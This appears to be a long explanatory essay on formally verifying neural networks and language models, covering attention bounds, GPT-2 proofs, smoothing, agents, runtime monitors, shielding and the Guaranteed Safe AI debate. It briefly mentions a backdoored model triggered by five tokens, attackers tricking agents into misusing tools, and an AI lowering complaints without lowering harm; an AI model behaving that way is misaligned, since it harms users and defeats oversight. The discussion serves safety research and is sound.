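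*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only the model's answers needs a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. A model may behave well on all but a few prompts. For example, someone might train it to misbehave whenever a prompt begins with five particular tokens. There are 10²⁵ possible five-token beginnings, so a year of random testing at a million prompts per second would have about a 3 in a trillion chance of finding the right one.

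A proof therefore has to use the weights and cover many prompts at once, as solvers do for other networks. The table compares two language models with networks from the verification competition. The Chinese company Moonshot released the Kimi K2 model with open weights in 2025.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's vision transformers | 2 or 3 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 4 or 16 picture patches |
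| VGG16 image classifier | 16 | 138 million | 150,528 pixel values |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | 124 million | 1,024 tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens |

No verifier can handle GPT-2 as a whole, even in its smallest version, released in 2019. That version has fewer parameters than VGG16, and α,β-CROWN settled every competition query about VGG16. GPT-2 is harder to verify because of the kind of calculation it performs and the inputs that a useful property would have to cover.

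The model also generates its answer one token at a time, adding each token to its input before it predicts the next, so a property of a 500-token answer involves 500 runs of the network. In most applications, each token is chosen at random according to probabilities the model calculates. In exact arithmetic these probabilities are never zero, so the claim "The model never writes this sentence" is false for every model that samples from its full vocabulary. The engineer has to prove an upper limit on the sentence's probability instead, or change the system so that it always picks the most probable token.

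### Why attention is hard to bound

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their characteristic component is attention, which lets each token collect information from others. For every token, an attention layer calculates a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, each with d numbers. Token i then receives a weighted average of the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(sum over all m of exp(sᵢₘ))

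outputᵢ = sum over all j of wᵢⱼvⱼ

The second line is the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but the score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Let a and b be two such quantities, each between −1 and 1. The tightest convex limits on their product are

|a + b| − 1 ≤ ab ≤ 1 − |a − b|

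At a = b = 0, the product is 0, but these limits allow anything from −1 to 1. With d = 64, the score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8. A verifier that bounds each product separately would therefore allow any score from −8 to 8 when the true score is 0. Raising a score by 8 makes its weight about 3,000 times as large relative to the others. Halving the ranges of both a and b cuts the error to a quarter, but halving the ranges of all 128 numbers in the two vectors would create 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) boxes.

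Softmax adds another error if the verifier doesn't track that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1 and both have the value 5. Their weighted average is always 5. But if the verifier bounds each weight separately, each can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, which gives an average between 1.2 and 8.8.

Transformers also normalise each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. If the verifier can establish only that the standard deviation is between 0.01 and 1, the division can enlarge the uncertainty a hundredfold. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers of the competition's vision transformers replaced this step with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants once training has ended.

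Splitting is also less effective. Fixing the state of a ReLU neuron makes it exactly linear, but GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function that stays curved however often the verifier splits its range, so the number of unstable neurons no longer limits the number of cases. Errors also build up from layer to layer. If each layer only doubled the excess width of the bounds, 3 layers would multiply it by 8, GPT-2's 12 layers by 4,096 and Kimi K2's 61 layers by about 2 × 10¹⁸.

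Memory is another limit. GPT-2 turns a 1,024-token input into vectors containing 786,432 numbers in total, and each layer has 3.1 million hidden neurons for an input of that length. Storing one linear bound for each hidden neuron in one layer, in terms of all the inputs, would take about 10 terabytes, whereas the graphics processor that most tools used in the competition has 24 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts α,β-CROWN's bound calculations to spread their matrices over several processors. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

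### From word changes to vision transformers

The first proofs about transformers concerned small classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. In 2020, Shi and colleagues calculated linear bounds through the attention layers of shallow transformers. They let the vectors that represent one or two words vary slightly and proved that the classification stayed the same. A year later, researchers at ETH Zurich used an extended form of zonotope to prove robustness to variations that were on average 28 times as large.

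A small neighbourhood of a word's vector may contain no other word, because a vocabulary has only tens of thousands of vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The proof then covers infinitely many vectors but only one sentence a person could type. Synonyms make a more useful input set. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. The verifier can enclose the five possible vectors for each word in a small set and check all the versions in one query. The ETH Zurich researchers succeeded on long sentences for which enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

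Six years after the first of these results, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the field as at a very early stage. Results on the competition's vision transformers support this assessment. These models split a 32 by 32 pixel image into 4 or 16 patches and treat each patch as a token, so their longest input has about as many tokens as a short sentence. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each query allows every pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an 8-bit camera can record, yet α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of 200 queries within the 100 seconds given to each.

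*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies the output of BERT-tiny, a two-layer transformer with 4.4 million parameters, in a neighbourhood of a given input. It also checks next-token predictions of GPT-2, but one bound in that calculation comes from 20 samples. Another sample from the same source has a chance of up to 1 in 21 of exceeding the largest of those 20, so the GPT-2 result is an estimate rather than a proof.

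In *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (September 2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed a new way to enclose sets of values inside GPT models, presented as a step toward verifying large ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) notes that SMT solvers and reachability methods have so far worked only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. This seems plausible for local properties such as resistance to synonyms, but a whole-domain property would need an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes in meaning, which the paper acknowledges nobody has.

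### GPT-2, one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified a narrower property at each layer of GPT-2. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does from its internal calculations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network whose neurons, called features, are easier to label. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, converts a layer's vector into a short list of active features, then reconstructs the vector from them.

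A safety auditor could use the features to spot dangerous requests. But in one example from the paper, a prompt activates features about cultivating a pathogen, and after a small change of wording the main features concern workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff therefore asked how far the autoencoder can deviate from the model when someone rewords a sentence. Let S be the autoencoder, H a set of possible vectors h at one layer, and δ the permitted error:

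for all h in H: |hᵢ − S(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every coordinate i

The proved error limits were below 1 at the first layer, but rewording can change the model's own vectors by about as much. The limits were larger at later layers, where attacks also found larger errors, so loose limits were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 on sets of vectors reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

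These queries leave out most of GPT-2. The property compares a vector with its own reconstruction, so the verifier analyses only the autoencoder. For a second type of stand-in network, the transcoder, it also analyses one of the model's ordinary layers, but never an attention layer. The model's earlier layers affect the queries only through H, the smallest convex set containing the vectors from a sample of reworded sentences. Other rewordings may produce vectors outside H, which the proof does not cover.

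To connect the layers, Ladner and Althoff suggest choosing a box of input vectors for each block and proving that the block maps every vector in its box into the next block's box. If this worked for all 12 blocks, the proof would cover the whole model for all the chosen rewordings. It does not work yet; at layer 6, for example, the set they could verify was about five times too small. They also got results for individual layers of larger models, including the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so loose bounds between layers are a bigger problem for this approach than the number of parameters.

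### A verified classifier behind an unverified model

Verifiers do much better on the competition's safeNLP benchmark because its queries cover only a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, and leave out Sentence-BERT, the language model that turns sentences into vectors. The benchmark's two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognising medical queries. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds each and refuted 61% of them.

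The refutations may overstate how often rewording fools the classifier, because a counterexample can be any point in the box around a sentence's rewordings, and there may be no sentence that produces that point. The box has 30 dimensions and about a billion corners, so a few dozen sentences leave nearly all of it empty. A new rewording may also fall outside a box that the verifier proved safe. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap.

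The engineer can measure the gap by collecting new rewordings from people who did not help build the boxes and counting how many land inside. If 70% do, the proof covers 70% of that sample, and the other 30% need ordinary testing. Larger boxes would catch more sentences, but they would be harder to verify and more likely to contain sentences that mean something else.

### Proofs based on how the model works

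If an engineer understands how a network solves its task, a proof of its performance can be much shorter than a list of cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers with a single attention layer that find the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, so a computer can try them all and calculate the exact accuracy. Lists of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, which is too many to try.

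Understanding how a network works can replace millions of checks with a short proof, as a simplified example with 16.8 million possible inputs shows. Suppose the attention score of a number t is 2t, and the network outputs the weighted average of four whole numbers, rounded to the nearest whole number. A number that is smaller than the largest by g has e⁻²ᵍ times the largest number's weight, so it lowers the average by at most g·e⁻²ᵍ. For whole numbers, this is at most 0.135, reached at g = 1. Three smaller numbers together therefore lower the average by at most 0.41, which is less than 0.5, so rounding always gives the largest number.

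A trained network is less regular. Suppose each score can deviate from 2t by up to 0.5 in either direction. In the worst case, the largest number's score is 0.5 too low and the scores of three numbers just below it are 0.5 too high. The average could then be too low by 0.52, and the proof fails. The actual deviations may never combine in this way, but showing that requires checking the combinations, which makes the proof longer again.

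Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee, using 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Each proof established a minimum accuracy over all possible input lists. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network gave stronger guarantees. The researchers identify small errors with no recognisable structure as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models, because a short proof has to assume that these errors add up in the worst possible way.

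In a later study from 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues explained how trained networks combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs ran only three times as fast as enumeration and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The errors that Ladner and Althoff found between GPT-2 and its stand-in networks would probably make any such guarantee worthless for that model. A helpful answer also has no exact definition, unlike the maximum of a list.

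### What is decidable in principle

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some input text, of any length, makes a given transformer produce a certain output. The result applies to transformers with exact arithmetic, as theorists usually define them. The proof translates an undecidable puzzle about fitting tiles together into a question about a transformer's output. The input text lists the tiles in order, and attention lets each position look up the neighbouring tiles and check that they fit. A text that passes all the checks is a solution to the puzzle.

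Whether any text makes a transformer produce a given output can become decidable when every number has a fixed number of bits. With this limited precision, a transformer cannot distinguish all the positions in a long text. For some types of such transformers, this means that if any text produces the output, one below a calculable length does too, so an algorithm only has to check texts up to that length. But this length can be exponential in the size of the transformer, and for some variants the problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly.

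Deployed language models have fixed precision and a maximum input length. If the method of choosing tokens is also fixed, any precisely stated property of a single answer is decidable, because there are finitely many prompts to try. The obstacle to a proof for a deployed chatbot is the number of prompts, which may be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, rather than undecidability.

### Guarantees with a failure rate

Statistical methods only require running the model, so they work for models of any size. If none of 3 million independent test prompts produces a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in a million. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still produce up to about 1,000 failures in that time. The tester also has to judge all 3 million answers, and an automatic judge makes mistakes.

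Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee about the next answer. Suppose a tester scores the harmfulness of answers to 999 prompts from the same source as future ones. The probability that the next answer scores higher than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000, however the model works internally. The verification tools NNV and n2v offer this method for large networks.

These guarantees depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers look for prompts that the test missed. If one prompt in 10¹² makes the model reveal dangerous instructions, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once an attacker finds and publishes that prompt, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it.

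Randomised smoothing avoids this assumption for small changes to a given text. Suppose a classifier has to recognise a harmful 20-word request. The system makes many copies, hides 16 randomly chosen words in each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 20% of the copies. So if the classifier originally labelled 85% of all possible copies "harmful", it still gives at least 65% that label, whichever word the attacker changes and whatever replaces it. If the attacker changes two words, at least one of them is visible in 37% of the copies, and the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority.

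The system estimates the 85% from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, for example 99.9%. It applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the classifier, and each request may need a thousand runs. The classifier also has to recognise harmful requests from four visible words, which limits its accuracy. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The guarantee is still a form of local robustness, so it does not cover a complete rephrasing of the request, which changes far more than one word.

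Any guarantee about a language model holds for one particular set of weights, but users of an online service normally can't see which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Such a proof would show a customer that the tested model is the one in use, but not that the response is correct or harmless.

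### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It may run programs, search the web, edit files and send messages, and it uses the results to select its next action. The agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, as a controller and its vehicle do. A few equations with measured error limits describe how an aircraft responds to a turn command, but no such equations exist for how a colleague will answer an email or what a website will contain tomorrow.

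An engineer could allow every outside response to be any text, so that a proof would hold whatever people and websites did. But if the agent reads 1,000 tokens in each of 100 steps, the responses can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. These include every text an attacker could write to trick the agent into misusing its tools, so most useful properties would probably be false. Excluding unrealistic responses would require a formula for realistic ones, and nobody has one for web pages or pictures.

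A chatbot has a maximum input length, but an agent that can write notes to files and read them later can continue a calculation indefinitely. With unlimited storage and time, it is undecidable in general whether such an agent will ever take a forbidden action, as it is for network controllers. Limiting the agent to a fixed number of steps makes the question decidable, but exhaustive verification would still have to cover an enormous number of possible responses.

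Failure rates are also harder to use for agents. As with control steps, small rates add up. If an agent makes one serious mistake per 10,000 independent steps, about 10% of its 1,000-step tasks will contain at least one. In practice the steps are not independent, since a wrong note in the agent's memory can affect everything it does afterwards. The agent's actions also change what it reads next, so a rate measured in one environment may not hold in another.

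Some properties of agents are easier to state than properties of chatbots, because commands to tools have a fixed format. For example, "The agent never deletes a file outside its own folder" is a condition on a file path. Proving that the language model will never issue a command that violates this condition is infeasible, but an ordinary program can check the path in every command before running it.

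## When the model is too large: proving a smaller part of the system

A program that checks the path in every delete command can protect a computer's other folders whatever the language model writes. The property to prove concerns only this checker:

for every command c: if the checker lets c run, then c deletes nothing outside the agent's folder

The model's weights do not appear in the formula, so the proof is the same length whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. The checker might have only twenty lines of code, but they have to be written carefully. The path "/agent/../payroll" starts with the agent's folder, but the two dots mean "go up one folder". A checker that looks only at the beginning of the path would let the agent delete the payroll records. The agent may also have other ways to delete a file, such as running a program it wrote. The engineer has to block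 these or send them through the checker too.

The insulin dose limits and the check on predicted line flows in power grids use the same idea. Engineers use runtime assurance and shielding for moving machines.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, an unverified controller normally runs the machine. At every control step, a monitor checks whether this controller can safely continue. If it can't, a simple verified controller takes over. Lui Sha described an influential version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. ASTM International has published a standard for using runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft.

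Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot towards a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the strongest acceleration the motor can produce, b the braking rate that the backup controller can always achieve, and T the time between checks. The monitor lets the network drive for one more step only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers if the network commands maximum acceleration for the whole step. The last term is the distance the robot then needs to stop. With v = 5 metres per second, a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared, and T = 0.1 seconds, the right-hand side is 0.51 + 3.38 = 3.89 metres. The backup controller brakes at any shorter distance.

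The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the robot can still stop in time at the start of a step, so d is at least v²/(2b). If the monitor lets the network drive, the robot can still stop in time at the end of the step, because the monitor's condition allows for the worst acceleration. If the backup controller brakes, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount. A robot that starts with enough room therefore never hits the wall. The proof holds for any length of time and for every possible network.

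For other machines, the engineer needs a set S of states that the backup controller never leaves and that contains no forbidden state. With F for the equations of motion, the monitor's condition at state x is

for every action u the network could choose: F(x, u) is in S

The amount of computation depends on the number of state variables and actions, and the network's inputs and neurons no longer matter.

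### What the monitor has to measure

The robot's monitor needs the distance, the speed, and limits on the errors in both. If the distance reading can be 0.2 metres too long and the speed reading 0.1 metres per second too low, the required distance reading rises from 3.89 to 4.23 metres.

The braking rate is harder to measure because it depends on the floor. If b falls to 2 on a wet floor, the robot needs 7.27 metres. The robot can't measure the grip until it brakes, so the engineer has to assume the most slippery floor it may drive on. That assumption slows the robot on every floor. Even on a dry one, it could travel at only 3.55 metres per second when it is 3.89 metres from the wall.

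The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If the distance comes from a camera and a second neural network, the proof depends on a network that nobody has verified. A laser scanner is simpler, but shiny surfaces would cause errors in this monitor, as they did in the racing car discussed earlier. The monitor must also allow for people moving. The robot takes 1.4 seconds to stop, so if someone can walk towards it at 2 metres per second, it needs another 2.8 metres of clearance. Even then, the monitor guarantees only that the robot is standing still when the person reaches it.

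Many machines can't use stopping as a fallback. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that simply disabling the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that brings it to a safe state. An aircraft can't stop, so its backup has to keep it away from other traffic, and proving that it does is again a closed-loop problem. The Airbus hybrid uses parts of the original score table as its backup instead of a newly written one.

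### Shielding

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the network in control. A program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state and stores the result in a table. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement learning, where the shield can also protect the machine during training.

Suppose the robot moves over a floor divided into cells, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the network can lower the speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and the robot then moves at the new speed. The program computes the table as follows:

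1. It marks every state in which all available actions drive the robot into the wall.
2. It marks every state in which all available actions lead either into the wall or to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark.

The first step marks three states: speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with none or one. The second step adds speed 3 with two free cells, because slowing to speed 2 would use up both cells and leave the robot in a marked state. The next pass finds nothing new. Every remaining state has at least one safe action:

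| Free cells ahead | Highest permitted new speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

When the robot has five free cells and a speed of 2, the shield lets the network slow down or keep its speed but blocks it from speeding up. Speeding up would leave two free cells at speed 3, and the robot would crash two steps later. If the wheels can slip, an action has several possible results, and the program treats the action as unsafe if any result is a marked state or a crash.

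The table needs an entry for every state, so it grows exponentially with the number of state variables, like the grids in the earlier estimates. Shielding therefore removes the difficulty of a large network, but not that of a machine with many state variables. Like other closed-loop proofs, it also depends on an accurate model of how the machine responds.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to general-purpose AI. Their position paper has 17 authors, including Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

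- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the simplest case, the verifier examines a single output u, such as a plan. Let W be a set of world models and p the highest acceptable risk:

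for every w in W: the probability of a violation after carrying out u, calculated with w, is at most p

The set W can represent uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. If experts disagree about how a river floods, W can contain all their models, and the plan must be safe under each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a proof about "the AI system (or its output)". Proving properties of the output matters most for large models, because the verifier can then treat the network as a black box. The AI's output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. This is a shield that uses a world model and a proof instead of the table.

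The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0 (none) to level 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The delivery robot's proof would reach level 10, because it is short enough for a person to read and check. But the robot's specification is only at level 3, the level for hand-written specifications of limited properties.

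A guarantee also weakens if the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down, or switching it to a safe mode, if it fails the next verification.

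### Proofs about programs and hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI run only as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect that this software generally won't be neural networks. Instead, AI tools would take the useful knowledge and algorithms that neural networks learn and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs. Secure chips would run only programs with such proofs.

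The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of code, so people can inspect it thoroughly. Only the checker has to come from a trusted source. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because the checker would reject any invalid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no alternative to proof, because by Gödel's completeness theorem a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. For a computer with finitely many states, every precisely defined property has either a proof or a counterexample, but the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. If a chatbot's good behaviour follows no simple pattern, the shortest proof might require checking all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

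The proposals therefore cover several kinds of object, none of which is a large neural network:

| What the proof covers | Example | What the neural network does |
|---|---|---|
| One output | a production plan for a power grid | proposes the plan |
| A controller with its monitor and backup | the delivery robot | drives until the monitor overrules it |
| A program | a translation from the language C to Rust | writes the program but is not part of it |
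| A device | a DNA synthesiser that refuses listed sequences | need not be involved |

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is true but doesn't affect any row of this table. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. That objection does affect the table.

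### Is there an adequate model of the world?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical systems. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

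Biological effects are harder still to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

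In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Omohundro also made the more practical point that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another participant replied that engineers mostly rely on measurements at the scale they work on, and that nobody has derived how water freezes from the fundamental theory alone. The delivery robot example supports both sides, because its proof needs no particle physics but does need a measured braking rate.

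A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals include much narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens. The correction is fair because comparing a sequence with a list requires no simulation of the body. But the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and Dickson's objection still applies to the broader goal, which also appears in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

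Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of an exact prediction. The verifier must show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This works for the robot if the set contains every way a person could walk at up to 2 metres per second. It is much less promising for a chatbot that might manipulate its users. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology. A small set would leave out real people, and a large one would include someone whom any sentence could persuade to do something harmful.

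Another critic there thought useful guarantees of this kind were unachievable but supported runtime monitoring, which the critic said would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring would still be useful even then, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and a monitor can detect some of the cases where it isn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator could then challenge a particular number, such as the braking rate. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so by then it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models. However, a model accurate enough to predict that one attack will work may not be accurate enough for a safety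 proof, which has to cover everything that could go wrong.

### Can anyone define harm?

Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so no test of the photograph alone can settle whether it is misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An engineer can instead measure something easier, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

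A participant in the same discussion showed that the problem arises even when only software is involved. A program could send a series of harmless-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To prove that the program never does this, the checker would need a description of every server on the internet, including bugs nobody has found.

Omohundro wants to protect the systems that AI might attack. For a server, the property to prove might be that no sequence of requests can make it reveal a cryptographic key. This is much easier to state, because the server's owner has its code. But every important system needs its own proof, and an AI could still do damage through unprotected systems.

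Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend stating properties for the whole system. An engineer can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels. They note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Training, for example, needs a measure to optimise. A proof depends more heavily on the statement, though, because people may treat the result as certain.

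Dickson describes supporters of guaranteed safe AI as expecting proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé rejected this description in a published reply, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm. For example, it could require "at most one serious injury per billion hours". This makes the goal more realistic, but someone still has to define a serious injury and calculate its probability.

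### Initial conditions and the right machine

Even a perfect world model needs data about the initial state of what it models. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that the data needed for strong guarantees about people will not be available soon.

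Dalrymple and colleagues had raised this problem in a footnote, using the example of whether a molecule is poisonous, which depends on the state of human cells as well as on the laws of physics. They propose inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty. This is sensible where a few measurements are enough, as with the robot's speed and distance. For a human body, the range of possible starting states may be so wide that there is almost nothing the verifier can prove harmless.

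Dickson also objects that a proof may not apply to the machine in use. A buyer of a verified DNA synthesiser can't see whether its chips match the design in the proof, and a chatbot's user can't see which program is running. Dickson therefore expects that such proofs would need continuous and intrusive inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. For online services, cryptographic proofs could help show which model produced an answer. A factory could still build the device incorrectly before any of these protections are active.

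### Can verified programs replace neural networks?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace general-purpose AI, because neural networks became popular for doing many things that nobody knows how to program. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that networks are better at learning algorithms than at running them, and that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently.

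So far this has worked only for simple tasks. The compact proofs described in the previous section depended on understanding small transformers, and even there, many small irregular errors weakened the results. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn everything it has learned into code. By then it might be too late for this method to make the first such systems safe.

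Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a safe tool can easily become part of an agent. A user can ask a planning program for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat the process in a loop. A proof that the program calculates plans correctly would not limit what the loop does. The user would need a separate checker to review each action before the loop carries it out.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

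The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple started the programme, which has run since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

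ARIA has since cancelled the programme's competition for a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects could finish.

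Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, states that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

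ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the objections about modelling the world. But the new focus avoids the worst of those objections, because a program's code describes it exactly and its owner can often state what the program should never do. Physical systems remain a later goal. For these, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, the same design as the delivery robot's.

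### What cheaper proof search changes

Until recently, finding proofs took so much work that only a few critical software components were verified. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has greatly reduced this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software under a person's supervision. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand.

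Several critical defects nevertheless escaped the proofs. This can happen whenever the stated conditions leave something out, and such omissions are easy to make. Ammann reports that general-purpose AI has translated the widely used compression library zlib into the proof language Lean and proved that

for every file x: decompress(compress(x)) = x

This is a useful whole-domain property, but a program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it too. The formula also doesn't cover files that the program did not compress, such as a damaged file or one that an attacker has prepared. An engineer would need further properties for these cases.

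Success also varies between proof languages. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one language but only 44% and 27% in two others. Those models are now more than a year old, so these rates probably understate what current models can do.

AI can also write the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. A research group with an unusual type of network may therefore no longer need years to develop a verifier for it.

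But on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images, Vibecheck settled almost exactly as many queries as α,β-CROWN. This suggests that the remaining queries are unsettled more because they are hard than because the tools are poorly programmed, although both tools use related methods and a new idea could still help.

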